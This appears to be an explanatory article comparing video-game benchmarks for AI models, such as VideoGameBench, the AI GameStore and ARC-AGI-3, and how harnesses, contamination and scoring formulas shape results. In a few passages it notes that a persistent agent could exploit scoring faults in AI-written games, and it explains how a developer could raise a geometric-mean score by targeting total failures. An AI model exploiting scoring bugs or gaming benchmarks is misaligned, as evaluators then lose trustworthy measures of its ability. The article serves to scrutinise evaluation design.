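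The secret games stop developers from tuning a harness to the test, but they are also popular games from the 1990s, so a model may have read walkthroughs for them, as it may have for the public games. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that guides to virtually all video games are online and that their precautions might not keep these guides out of training data. Comparing scores on the public and secret games might have shown whether tuning helped, but nearly every score was zero, so the comparison could not show this.

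### Switching parts of the harness on and off

Hu and colleagues took the opposite approach and built a substantial harness whose parts evaluators can switch off. A perception module turns the picture into text, such as "Box at (2,3)". A memory module records recent positions and moves, and lessons the model has drawn from its mistakes. Evaluators can also run models with or without long reasoning before each move.

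Without the harness, 40% of the runs in the 2025 version of *lmgame-Bench* failed to beat random play, even with text-only models left out. More than three-quarters of the models often scored nothing on Sokoban or Ace Attorney. With the harness, 86.7% of runs beat random play, and scores rose significantly on every game except Super Mario Bros. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) also divides its harness into perception, memory and reasoning, and reports that each part contributes differently.

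A harness like this makes it easier to tell models apart, but it changes what the benchmark measures. For the grid games, the perception module reads the position directly from the game's software, which VideoGameBench forbids. A model that sees badly but plans well then looks much better. This is reasonable for measuring planning, but misleading for measuring how the model would do if it received the game as a person does.

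In Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney, the harness uses OpenAI's o3 to describe the screen for the models under test, which include o3 itself. OpenAI's o3 and o1 took the top two places overall. They may have been the strongest models, but descriptions written by o3 could also suit o3 and related models better than others. The descriptions could instead help weaker models by doing part of their work. An evaluator could check by rerunning the games with another company's model writing the descriptions.

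Hu and colleagues found that carefully written but differently worded prompts could produce scores more than a standard deviation apart, so they automatically searched for the prompt with the best average result across the target models. This reduced the variation in scores between starting prompts by 34% to 63% in games such as 2048. The method is fairer than writing prompts around one model, but it tunes the harness to a particular group of models.

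Popular games are also becoming training material. After reinforcement learning on Sokoban and Tetris, the language models in the study improved at other games and at planning tasks such as Blocksworld, which involves stacking blocks. This is evidence that the games exercise general skills, but it also means a developer can raise scores by training directly on the test games, as Atari researchers did when they tuned on the same games they reported scores on.

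### Who finished Pokémon?

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero on Pokémon Crystal in VideoGameBench, but it finished a very similar game, Pokémon Blue, on a livestream called Gemini Plays Pokémon. The table compares the two set-ups as Zhang and colleagues describe them.

| | Gemini Plays Pokémon | VideoGameBench |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | screen with added overlays | raw screen |
| Finding a route | special tools help | the model works it out from the picture |
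| Memory | special tools help | the model's own notes |
| Advice | hints about the game, sometimes direct instructions | goals and controls only |
| Changes during play | the developer updated the harness and prompts several times | none |
| Result | finished the game | did not reach the first checkpoint |

Gemini still had to decide what to do next over a very long game, which a route finder can't do. But the harness handled much of the navigation and remembering, which models failed at in VideoGameBench, and a developer stepped in when the set-up wasn't working. The livestream therefore shows what Gemini, its tools and a developer could do together. According to AInauten's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* (2026), a summary of an interview with Togelius, Gemini won in May 2025, but it took far longer than a person would need and made odd, repetitive mistakes.

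Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to their stricter rules. That is probably mostly right, but the games were also different, and VideoGameBench stopped runs that weren't making enough progress, while the livestream kept going. To measure how much each tool contributed, someone would have to compare equally long runs of one game with that tool switched on and off.

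Anthropic's Claude has its own livestream, Claude Plays Pokémon, run by David Hershey. Viewers compare such runs, but when each model has a different harness, a faster finish may only mean that one harness has better tools. Zhang and colleagues consider game-specific harnesses a useful upper bound because they indicate which abilities a general agent would need to supply for itself.

### Rebuilding popular games

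Hiding the titles doesn't prevent contamination, which is one reason Ying and colleagues' AI GameStore uses simplified remakes of popular games instead of the originals. Even if a model's training data includes guides to Angry Birds, those guides won't cover the levels in the remake.

The researchers started with 7,500 entries, the top 100 games in each of five App Store categories in 15 countries, and added 500 independent games from the PC game store Steam. Many hits presumably appear on several countries' charts, so the number of different games is smaller. The researchers filtered the list by reviews and ratings, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each remaining game could be written in JavaScript, scored numerically, and played in a few minutes without special knowledge of the kind poker requires.

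After Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a remake, a language model wrote scripts to test it by simulating key presses, and then fixed the bugs they found. Next, the researchers asked for corrections, which took an average of 4.7 rounds per game. Producing a finished game took about half an hour. The researchers published ten of the 100 games and kept the rest private.

The evidence that the remakes resemble their originals covers only the ten public games. Twenty-five people played a remake for two minutes, then watched a 30-second clip of the original and one of an unrelated game, and rated how similar each was to the remake. They rated the originals as far more similar in looks, rules and the abilities they demanded.

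Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people online to provide the human scores. Each played ten randomly assigned games once, for two minutes per game. The human median for each game is therefore based on about ten or eleven people, all beginners at that game.

Seven models played each game three times through a harness that paused the game every second. At each pause, the model received recent screenshots, its own notes and a description of the game, and chose its key presses for the next second in 0.2-second steps. The best model, GPT-5.2, reached 8.5% of the human median, and the weakest, Qwen-3-VL-32B, about 5%. The models took roughly 12 to 18 times as long as people. On most of the games where they made progress, they scored 10% to 30% of the human level, and on a few easy ones they beat the median person. On 30% to 40% of the games they scored almost nothing.

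The models played badly despite their prior knowledge. In the remake of Angry Birds, GPT-5.2 often shot horizontally as if gravity didn't exist, and sometimes away from the target. In a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids, it repeatedly tried pours that the rules forbid, while people made the same mistake early on and then stopped. Ying and colleagues accept that no benchmark can rule out all help from related games, but with scores this low, contamination can't be inflating the results much.

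The games test some abilities far more than others, which affects the average score. Three of the researchers rated what each game demands, and the table groups the models' scores by each game's main demand.

| Main demand | Games | Models' score (human median = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising and matching what is on screen | 17 | 15.5 |
| Timing and coordination | 38 | 8.3 |
| Predicting how objects move | 6 | 6.9 |
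| Several demands equally | 29 | 4.7 |
| Working out hidden rules | 3 | 4.2 |
| Planning | 4 | 3.6 |
| Reasoning about other players | 1 | 3.4 |

More than half the games fall into the two groups where models did best, and no game mainly demands memory. A collection with more planning games would probably have given a lower average.

### Which biases come back

Remaking the games reduces contamination but loses some of the independence that made commercial games attractive. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which selected the suitable games, was also one of the seven models tested. It came fourth, so selecting the games doesn't seem to have helped it much. But the benchmark is limited to games that Gemini classified as convertible and Claude could program, so long stories, large strategy games and anything without an obvious score had little chance of being included.

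The researchers also adapted the set-up to the models' weaknesses. The keyboard-only rule turns each step into something like a multiple-choice question. People played at 60 frames a second without a break, while the models had unlimited time to think during each pause. The models did badly despite these advantages, which makes the gap between people and models more convincing.

Other choices put the models at a disadvantage. A model can change its key presses only five times a second and can't react until the next pause. Ying and colleagues tested whether this mattered by looking only at games that need little timing or coordination. The models scored about the same (between 5.9% and 8.2%), so slow reactions don't explain most of the gap.

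Code written by a model can also contain faults that are easy to miss. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Opus 4.6 recreate two popular card games, Slay the Spire and Balatro, as text programs. The results were mostly playable but somewhat broken, and closer examination later revealed less obvious problems. GameStore games are much simpler, and a person played each one. But half an hour of correction could still leave a scoring fault that a persistent agent would find, and the best-playing future models would be the most likely to exploit it.

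The models' order on the GameStore closely matched their order on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking of language models, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This is some evidence that the remakes don't strongly favour one company's models, since the two orders would probably differ more if they did. But the comparison covers only seven models, and both rankings could share a bias towards language models over other kinds of system.

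Ying and colleagues have since tested one newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. It scored 12.5% on the ten public games, compared with 5.9% for Opus 4.5 in the standard harness. They take this as a sign that a stronger harness can raise scores, but the model also changed, so either could be responsible. The improvement itself is uncertain, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 on those games runs from about 2% to 17%. The study doesn't include newer and much stronger models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so 8.5% describes the models of late 2025, not current ones.

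### What counts as zero

The 8.5% also depends on the minimum score Ying and colleagues chose, which has nothing to do with the games. They combine the 100 scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the hundredth root. This stops a few very high scores from dominating, but a single zero would make the whole result zero, so they count every score below 1% of the human median as 1%.

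This floor matters when a model fails many games completely. If a share p of the games sits at the floor f, and the model scores s on all the others, then

geometric mean = f^p × s^(1 − p)

Suppose model A scores 0 on 35 games and 40 on the other 65. With a floor of 1, its geometric mean is 1^0.35 × 40^0.65, or about 11. Model B scores 8 on every game, so the floor doesn't affect its mean.

| Floor | Model A | Model B |
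|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.3 | 8 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 2.2 | 8 |

Model A wins if the floor is 1 and loses if it is 0.1, even though neither model's play changed. A's arithmetic mean is 26 and its median is 40, so a reader who saw only the geometric mean might badly misjudge A's ability.

The real results show a similar pattern. If nearly all the GameStore's near-zero scores were true zeros, lowering the floor from 1 to 0.1 would cut the best model's score from 8.5% to between 3.4% and 4.3%. The seven models' scores relative to each other would change less, because they all failed completely on a similar share of games.

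The formula also affects which improvements count most. If a model's score on one game out of 100 rises from 0 to 10, its geometric mean rises by about 2.3%. If the score rises from 40 to 100, the median human score, the mean rises by only 0.9%. A developer trying to climb the leaderboard would do better to turn total failures into weak play than to bring mediocre play up to the human median. Publishing the share of games at the floor alongside the mean would make this strategy visible.

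### The top 100 games in the shop

Togelius has since proposed a harder test in a 2026 position paper with Yannakakis and Earle. An AI system would have to play and win any of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without training on them beforehand, in about the time a person would need. The three write that the field is "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting" this challenge, according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. *Language and Thought* (2025), a paper about whether reasoning depends on language, had already proposed much the same test, and its author promised to accept a system that learned new games at human speed as a refutation.

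Togelius and his co-authors argue that each main approach lacks something the test requires. Reinforcement learning agents need far more practice than people and may fail after a change of colours. Planners need a fast, accurate simulator, which most modern games don't provide. Language models learn mainly from text rather than from sequences of game positions and actions. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* reports that Togelius and his co-authors think these models' successes often depend on harnesses built for one game. They do see programming as a "game" that AI has mastered, because it has clear rules, quick feedback and plenty of training data.

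By Popular Science's conversion, the curiosity-driven reinforcement learning agent in Dubey and colleagues' study needed 37 hours of continuous play to finish a simple platform game, while people needed less than two minutes. Togelius and his co-authors suggest a budget of perhaps tens of hours for a new commercial game, so this agent would have used most or all of it on that simple game.

Their claim that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it hasn't seen was too strong even for the models of the time. NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* quotes Togelius as saying, after he updated an older game benchmark, "They absolutely suck." But the models tested on the GameStore made some progress on about two-thirds of its games, and Gemini 3 Flash tied with the best search program on the GVGAI games, which Togelius helped to adapt for language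 models. These results concern small games and partial progress, so they don't contradict the claim that AI is far from winning a hundred large commercial games.

"Not even seriously attempting" is also open to dispute. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, an agent that uses Gemini to reason about 3D games, including some it wasn't trained on. In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) describe SIMA 2 and NitroGen as agents that carry the same trained network from one commercial game to another. They warn that doing well in one game and transferring to another are separate achievements, and that even broadly trained agents still rely on structure supplied by particular games. Neither system has passed anything like the top-100 test.

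Individuals are trying smaller versions. vjeux, a programmer and blogger, has offered $10,000 for an AI that can beat the Steam game Gambonanza by itself with no prior knowledge of it. vjeux won in about two hours on a first, casual attempt. One game is a narrow test, and because the title is public, entrants could prepare for it in ways the rule against prior knowledge would have to exclude.

The strongest current models have also played unfamiliar games. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have both been evaluated on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without written instructions. AI researchers designed these games as a test, so the results don't directly show how the models would do on popular App Store games.

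The top-100 test has its own contamination problem. People write most about popular games, and shop charts often include titles that are years old, so nearly every language model has probably been trained on text about some of them. An evaluator could instead freeze a model, cut off its access to the web and test it on games released afterwards. That would rule out guides to those games, but not what the model had learned about their genres. The evaluator would also have to choose games before anyone knows whether they will be popular, or test quickly once they are.

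Winning is also hard to define in many popular games. Popular Science gives the example of Red Dead Redemption, a Western adventure whose missions have clear endings but whose larger aim is to live as a troubled outlaw. Ying and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only games with a numerical score. An evaluator who wanted to include every game on the chart would have to decide what counts as finishing each one, and those choices could favour one kind of agent over another.

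New games are also increasingly made with AI. McFerran (2026), in *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'*, reports that almost half of the games released on Steam in October 2026 used generative AI, compared with 1.7% in January 2024. That use could range from a single picture to most of the code. A game with AI-drawn scenery can still have rules designed only by people, but if Claude wrote the rules, testing Claude on that game raises the same question as the GameStore. Evaluators who rely on new commercial games will therefore have to ask how each one was made.

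## How do games designed as AI tests compare?

Evaluators can also avoid the contamination that comes with popular games by commissioning new ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, set up its own game studio to do this, and in March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games. Because the studio designed these games to test AI, they lack the independence of commercial games, but the studio could keep most of them secret and decide what knowledge they require.

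### A game without instructions

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. On every turn the player sees the grid and can press one of five keys, click on a cell or undo. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the shapes are, what the keys do or what counts as winning. ARC Prize tells a model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply.

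The foundation published its design rules in a technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Designers may assume that players have only what the paper calls core knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They can't use letters, numbers, pictures of keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". This rules out many of the clues that Dubey and colleagues had to hide from their players one at a time. A new game also mustn't resemble existing video games or the studio's earlier ones. To compare two of its own games, the studio looks for one program that solves both. If that program is no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar.

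Software then played each game for up to a million steps to check that random moves couldn't win any level except the first, which serves as a tutorial. Next, the studio paid members of the public to try the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and nobody played the same one twice. A game qualified only if at least two people completed every level. The studio tested 414 candidate games on people and ended up with 135.

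It published 25 of these. Another 55, the semi-private set, are for testing companies' models, which means sending the games to the companies' servers. The last 55 are for a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and very few people have access to them.

### Scoring one level

The score depends on how many actions the AI takes to finish a level compared with people who were also playing it for the first time. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule:

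level score = (h / a)², with a maximum of 1.15

Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took. If the baseline for a level is 20 actions and the AI takes 25, h/a is 0.8 and the level score is 0.64. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 0.25, and one that takes ten times as many gets 0.01.

Later levels count for more because the player must combine what they learned in earlier ones. Real games have at least six levels, but five are enough to show the calculation.

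| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1.15 (reduced from 4.00) |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 40 | not finished | 0 |

The game score is the weighted average, (1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1.00 + 3 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15, or about 40%. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels the AI finished, which is 10/15 here. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

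The baseline for each level is roughly the median action count of the people who finished it, so people who gave up don't affect the baseline. A score of 100% therefore means playing as efficiently as a typical person who finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) got through every level. All ten people who tried one game beat it, but only two of 14 beat another. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people beat each one. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

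### From 0.5% to 100%

Scores on the semi-private games rose quickly. At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.50%. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) put the best verified score at 1.5% at the end of June. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different results for the same model, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported a similar gap in December.

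| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard harness is minimal and works the same way for every company's model. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context-management features that each company designed for its own models. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

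Other harnesses had already scored at or near 100% on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write each game's rules as a program, check its predictions against what happened on the screen, and use it to plan. They used a stronger model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which can only raise the total. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system took Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. More software doesn't always help, though. OpenClaw, a harness that ARC Prize adapted to the games, scored 5.2% on the public set, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

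### The two settings that tripled OpenAI's score

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed using only the screen image. It had also won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed the official harness for two kinds of forgetting.

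A reasoning model writes out private working before it answers. The harness deleted this working after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some short notes but not the plans behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most 42 grids. According to the technical paper, one level takes a person about 50 actions. A model that took as many would no longer be able to see the start of the level by the time it finished.

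OpenAI reran the 25 public games, keeping the model's private reasoning and using compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI published only the combined effect, so it isn't clear how much each setting contributed.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the interface it recommends to evaluators. But the two settings are not specific to puzzle games, and OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. ARC Prize then confirmed in its own tests that harnesses of this kind affect scores. At the same reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter.

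The Next Web criticised OpenAI for promoting the 99.9% in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a headline that goes too far because the new model and the adapter each account for a large part of the improvement. With much the same settings, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3%, though on the public games, and the best score on the standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September.

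### Why ARC Prize kept a standard harness

ARC Prize wants to measure how a system copes with problems nobody prepared it for, and it worries that a high score may reflect the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness. To illustrate this, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. It also argued that giving every model the same prompt and no tools makes comparisons fair.

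ARC Prize's main evidence on harnesses comes from an experiment in which outside researchers built them with access to only three of the public games. It then tested them on the whole public set. On a variant of a game called tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, bp35, it scored 0% both ways. ARC Prize concluded that harness gains on familiar games don't carry over to unfamiliar ones. But tr87 wasn't one of the three games, so the harness helped on at least one game that was new to its builders. The results are better evidence that gains vary from game to game.

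The argument is strong against a harness full of hints about puzzle grids, but much weaker against one that keeps a model's own reasoning. ARC Prize itself expected good general ideas from harnesses to be built into companies' products, as step-by-step reasoning was. It now publishes results for both harnesses and, in its testing policy, treats them as answers to different questions.

Using the same harness for every model can still favour some of them. The standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it puts in its reply, which favours models that write useful notes there over models that reason in private. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points on the standard harness and by 2.5 points with the adapters. The adapter scores are more relevant to a company that plans to use these models through their makers' products, but they are now so close to 100%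 that they barely separate the models.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't specify how to show the game to a model, which could be through images, grids of symbols, summaries of the objects or lists of what changed since the last move. Evaluators face the same decision with Pokémon or Super Mario Bros. Making new games doesn't remove this source of bias, although a turn-based game with a handful of actions leaves fewer decisions to argue about.

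### Choosing tasks that current methods fail

Designers who know current methods well can also bias a test against them, by picking tasks on which those methods fail.

Suppose a popular method and a little-known one each solve 50 of 100 tasks, and 25 of those tasks are solved by both. A designer who wants a hard test drops the 50 tasks that the popular method solves. On the remaining 50, the popular method scores 0% and the little-known one scores 50%, although they are equally good across the full 100.

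This kind of selection can also exaggerate progress. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task, it will fail about 70 out of 100 on one attempt. If the designer builds a benchmark from those 70, the model's first score is zero, but rerunning it would give about 30% even though the model hasn't improved.

ARC Prize openly seeks tasks that are hard for AI. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), it promised that its previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, would be "verified easy for humans, harder for AI". ARC Prize (2026) describes the new games as easy and even fun for people but hard for today's AI. According to the technical paper, the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level general intelligence. Because that gap changes, ARC Prize releases new versions. The winning score in its ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026,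 and Faisal reports that an ARC-AGI-4, about inventing new ideas, is due in early 2027.

However, ARC-AGI-3's game selection was milder than the example's. The filters in its technical paper concern people and random play, and none removes a game because a leading model solved it. If the designers' knowledge of AI biased the test, it probably did so mainly through their design rules. Language models know a great deal from text, and the rules exclude language, cultural knowledge, instructions and anything like an existing game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* attributed the models' scores below 1% at launch to these exclusions, saying the benchmark "strips away their biggest advantages".

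Human testing pushed in the same direction. The studio revised or dropped games that people couldn't finish, but it had no matching rule for games that no AI could finish. That makes sense if the aim is to find what people can do and machines can't, but it means the 0.5% score in March doesn't estimate how AI compares with people over a neutral range of tasks. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved an open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, but scored 7.8% on these games.

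ARC Prize can reply that it never offered the benchmark as a neutral range of tasks. It said from the start that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and after Astra's result it acknowledged that the games are narrow, predictable and closed-ended. The scores also count against the most serious version of the objection. Language models' scores rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in about six months, so nothing in the games shut them out.

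The design of commercial games from the 1980s and 1990s, at least, is free of this bias, because there were no language models whose weaknesses a designer could target.

### Moves are expensive and thinking is free

The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions that affect the game. Between moves, a system can reason for any length of time, or write and run programs if its harness allows that, without losing points. This favours systems that think a lot and act little over those that learn by practising. The curiosity-driven agent in Dubey and colleagues' study, which needed roughly 1,300 times as many actions as people, would score about 0.00006% under this formula. When testing expensive models, ARC Prize also stops an attempt once the model has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, because it could then earn at most 4% for that level.

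The Atari benchmark has roughly the opposite bias, because an agent can practise for 200 million frames without penalty. ARC Prize defends its own approach by arguing that intelligence is the ability to learn efficiently, and that a system which blindly tries everything is less intelligent than one that works out the rules. In a 2025 preview, the two leading entries still explored widely in the hope of finding a winning combination. The better one, a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen, scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

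Squaring the efficiency can also change which system wins. Suppose one agent finishes all five levels of a game using twice the baseline actions on each, while another matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck. The first agent scores 25% and the second 40%, but without the square the first would score 50% and win. ARC Prize squares efficiency to separate near-human play from wasteful play. This is a reasonable aim, but a reader who cares most about finishing the game would rank the first agent higher.

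The score also excludes cost, which ARC Prize publishes alongside it. GPT-6 Astra's run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 per game. The human testers received about $130 for a session in which they typically tried nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

### What hidden games protect against

The clearest advantage of purpose-built games is that they can be kept hidden. ARC Prize can do this for as long as it controls access, whereas a commercial game is public from the day it goes on sale. No walkthrough of the 110 hidden games should exist for a model to have read, and developers can't adjust their systems to particular games they have never seen.

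Companies can still prepare for the type of game. Once the 25 public games were out, a company could have generated thousands of similar ones and trained on them. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks, which consisted of coloured grid puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on one of these benchmarks, the model matched numbers to the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt neither named the benchmark nor explained the colours. ARC Prize therefore gave the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 different mechanics from the public ones. That should make training on similar games less useful, although it would still teach a model how to approach a grid game without instructions.

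The Kaggle competition shows that legitimate preparation can produce high scores. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that runs a compressed open-source language model on one graphics processor for nine hours, without internet access. Its agents test guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games, and Frieder credits many complementary engineering choices rather than any single one. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Both scores are close to GPT-6.2 Astra's on the standard harness, though the test games may have differed. ARC Prize keeps systems built specially for these games off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure how models do without such preparation.

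The semi-private games also become less secret with use, because every test of a company's model sends them to that company's servers. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to keep the data, but acknowledges in its policy that some leakage is possible over time. To detect leakage, it watches for changes in the gap between scores on the public and semi-private games. This works only if ARC Prize knows which set is harder, and its documents disagree. The technical paper describes the public games as materially easier than the hidden ones, while the testing policy describes the public set as harder than the semi-private one. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones fit the technical paper's description. If the policy is right, the same gap could mean that the model was better prepared for the public games.
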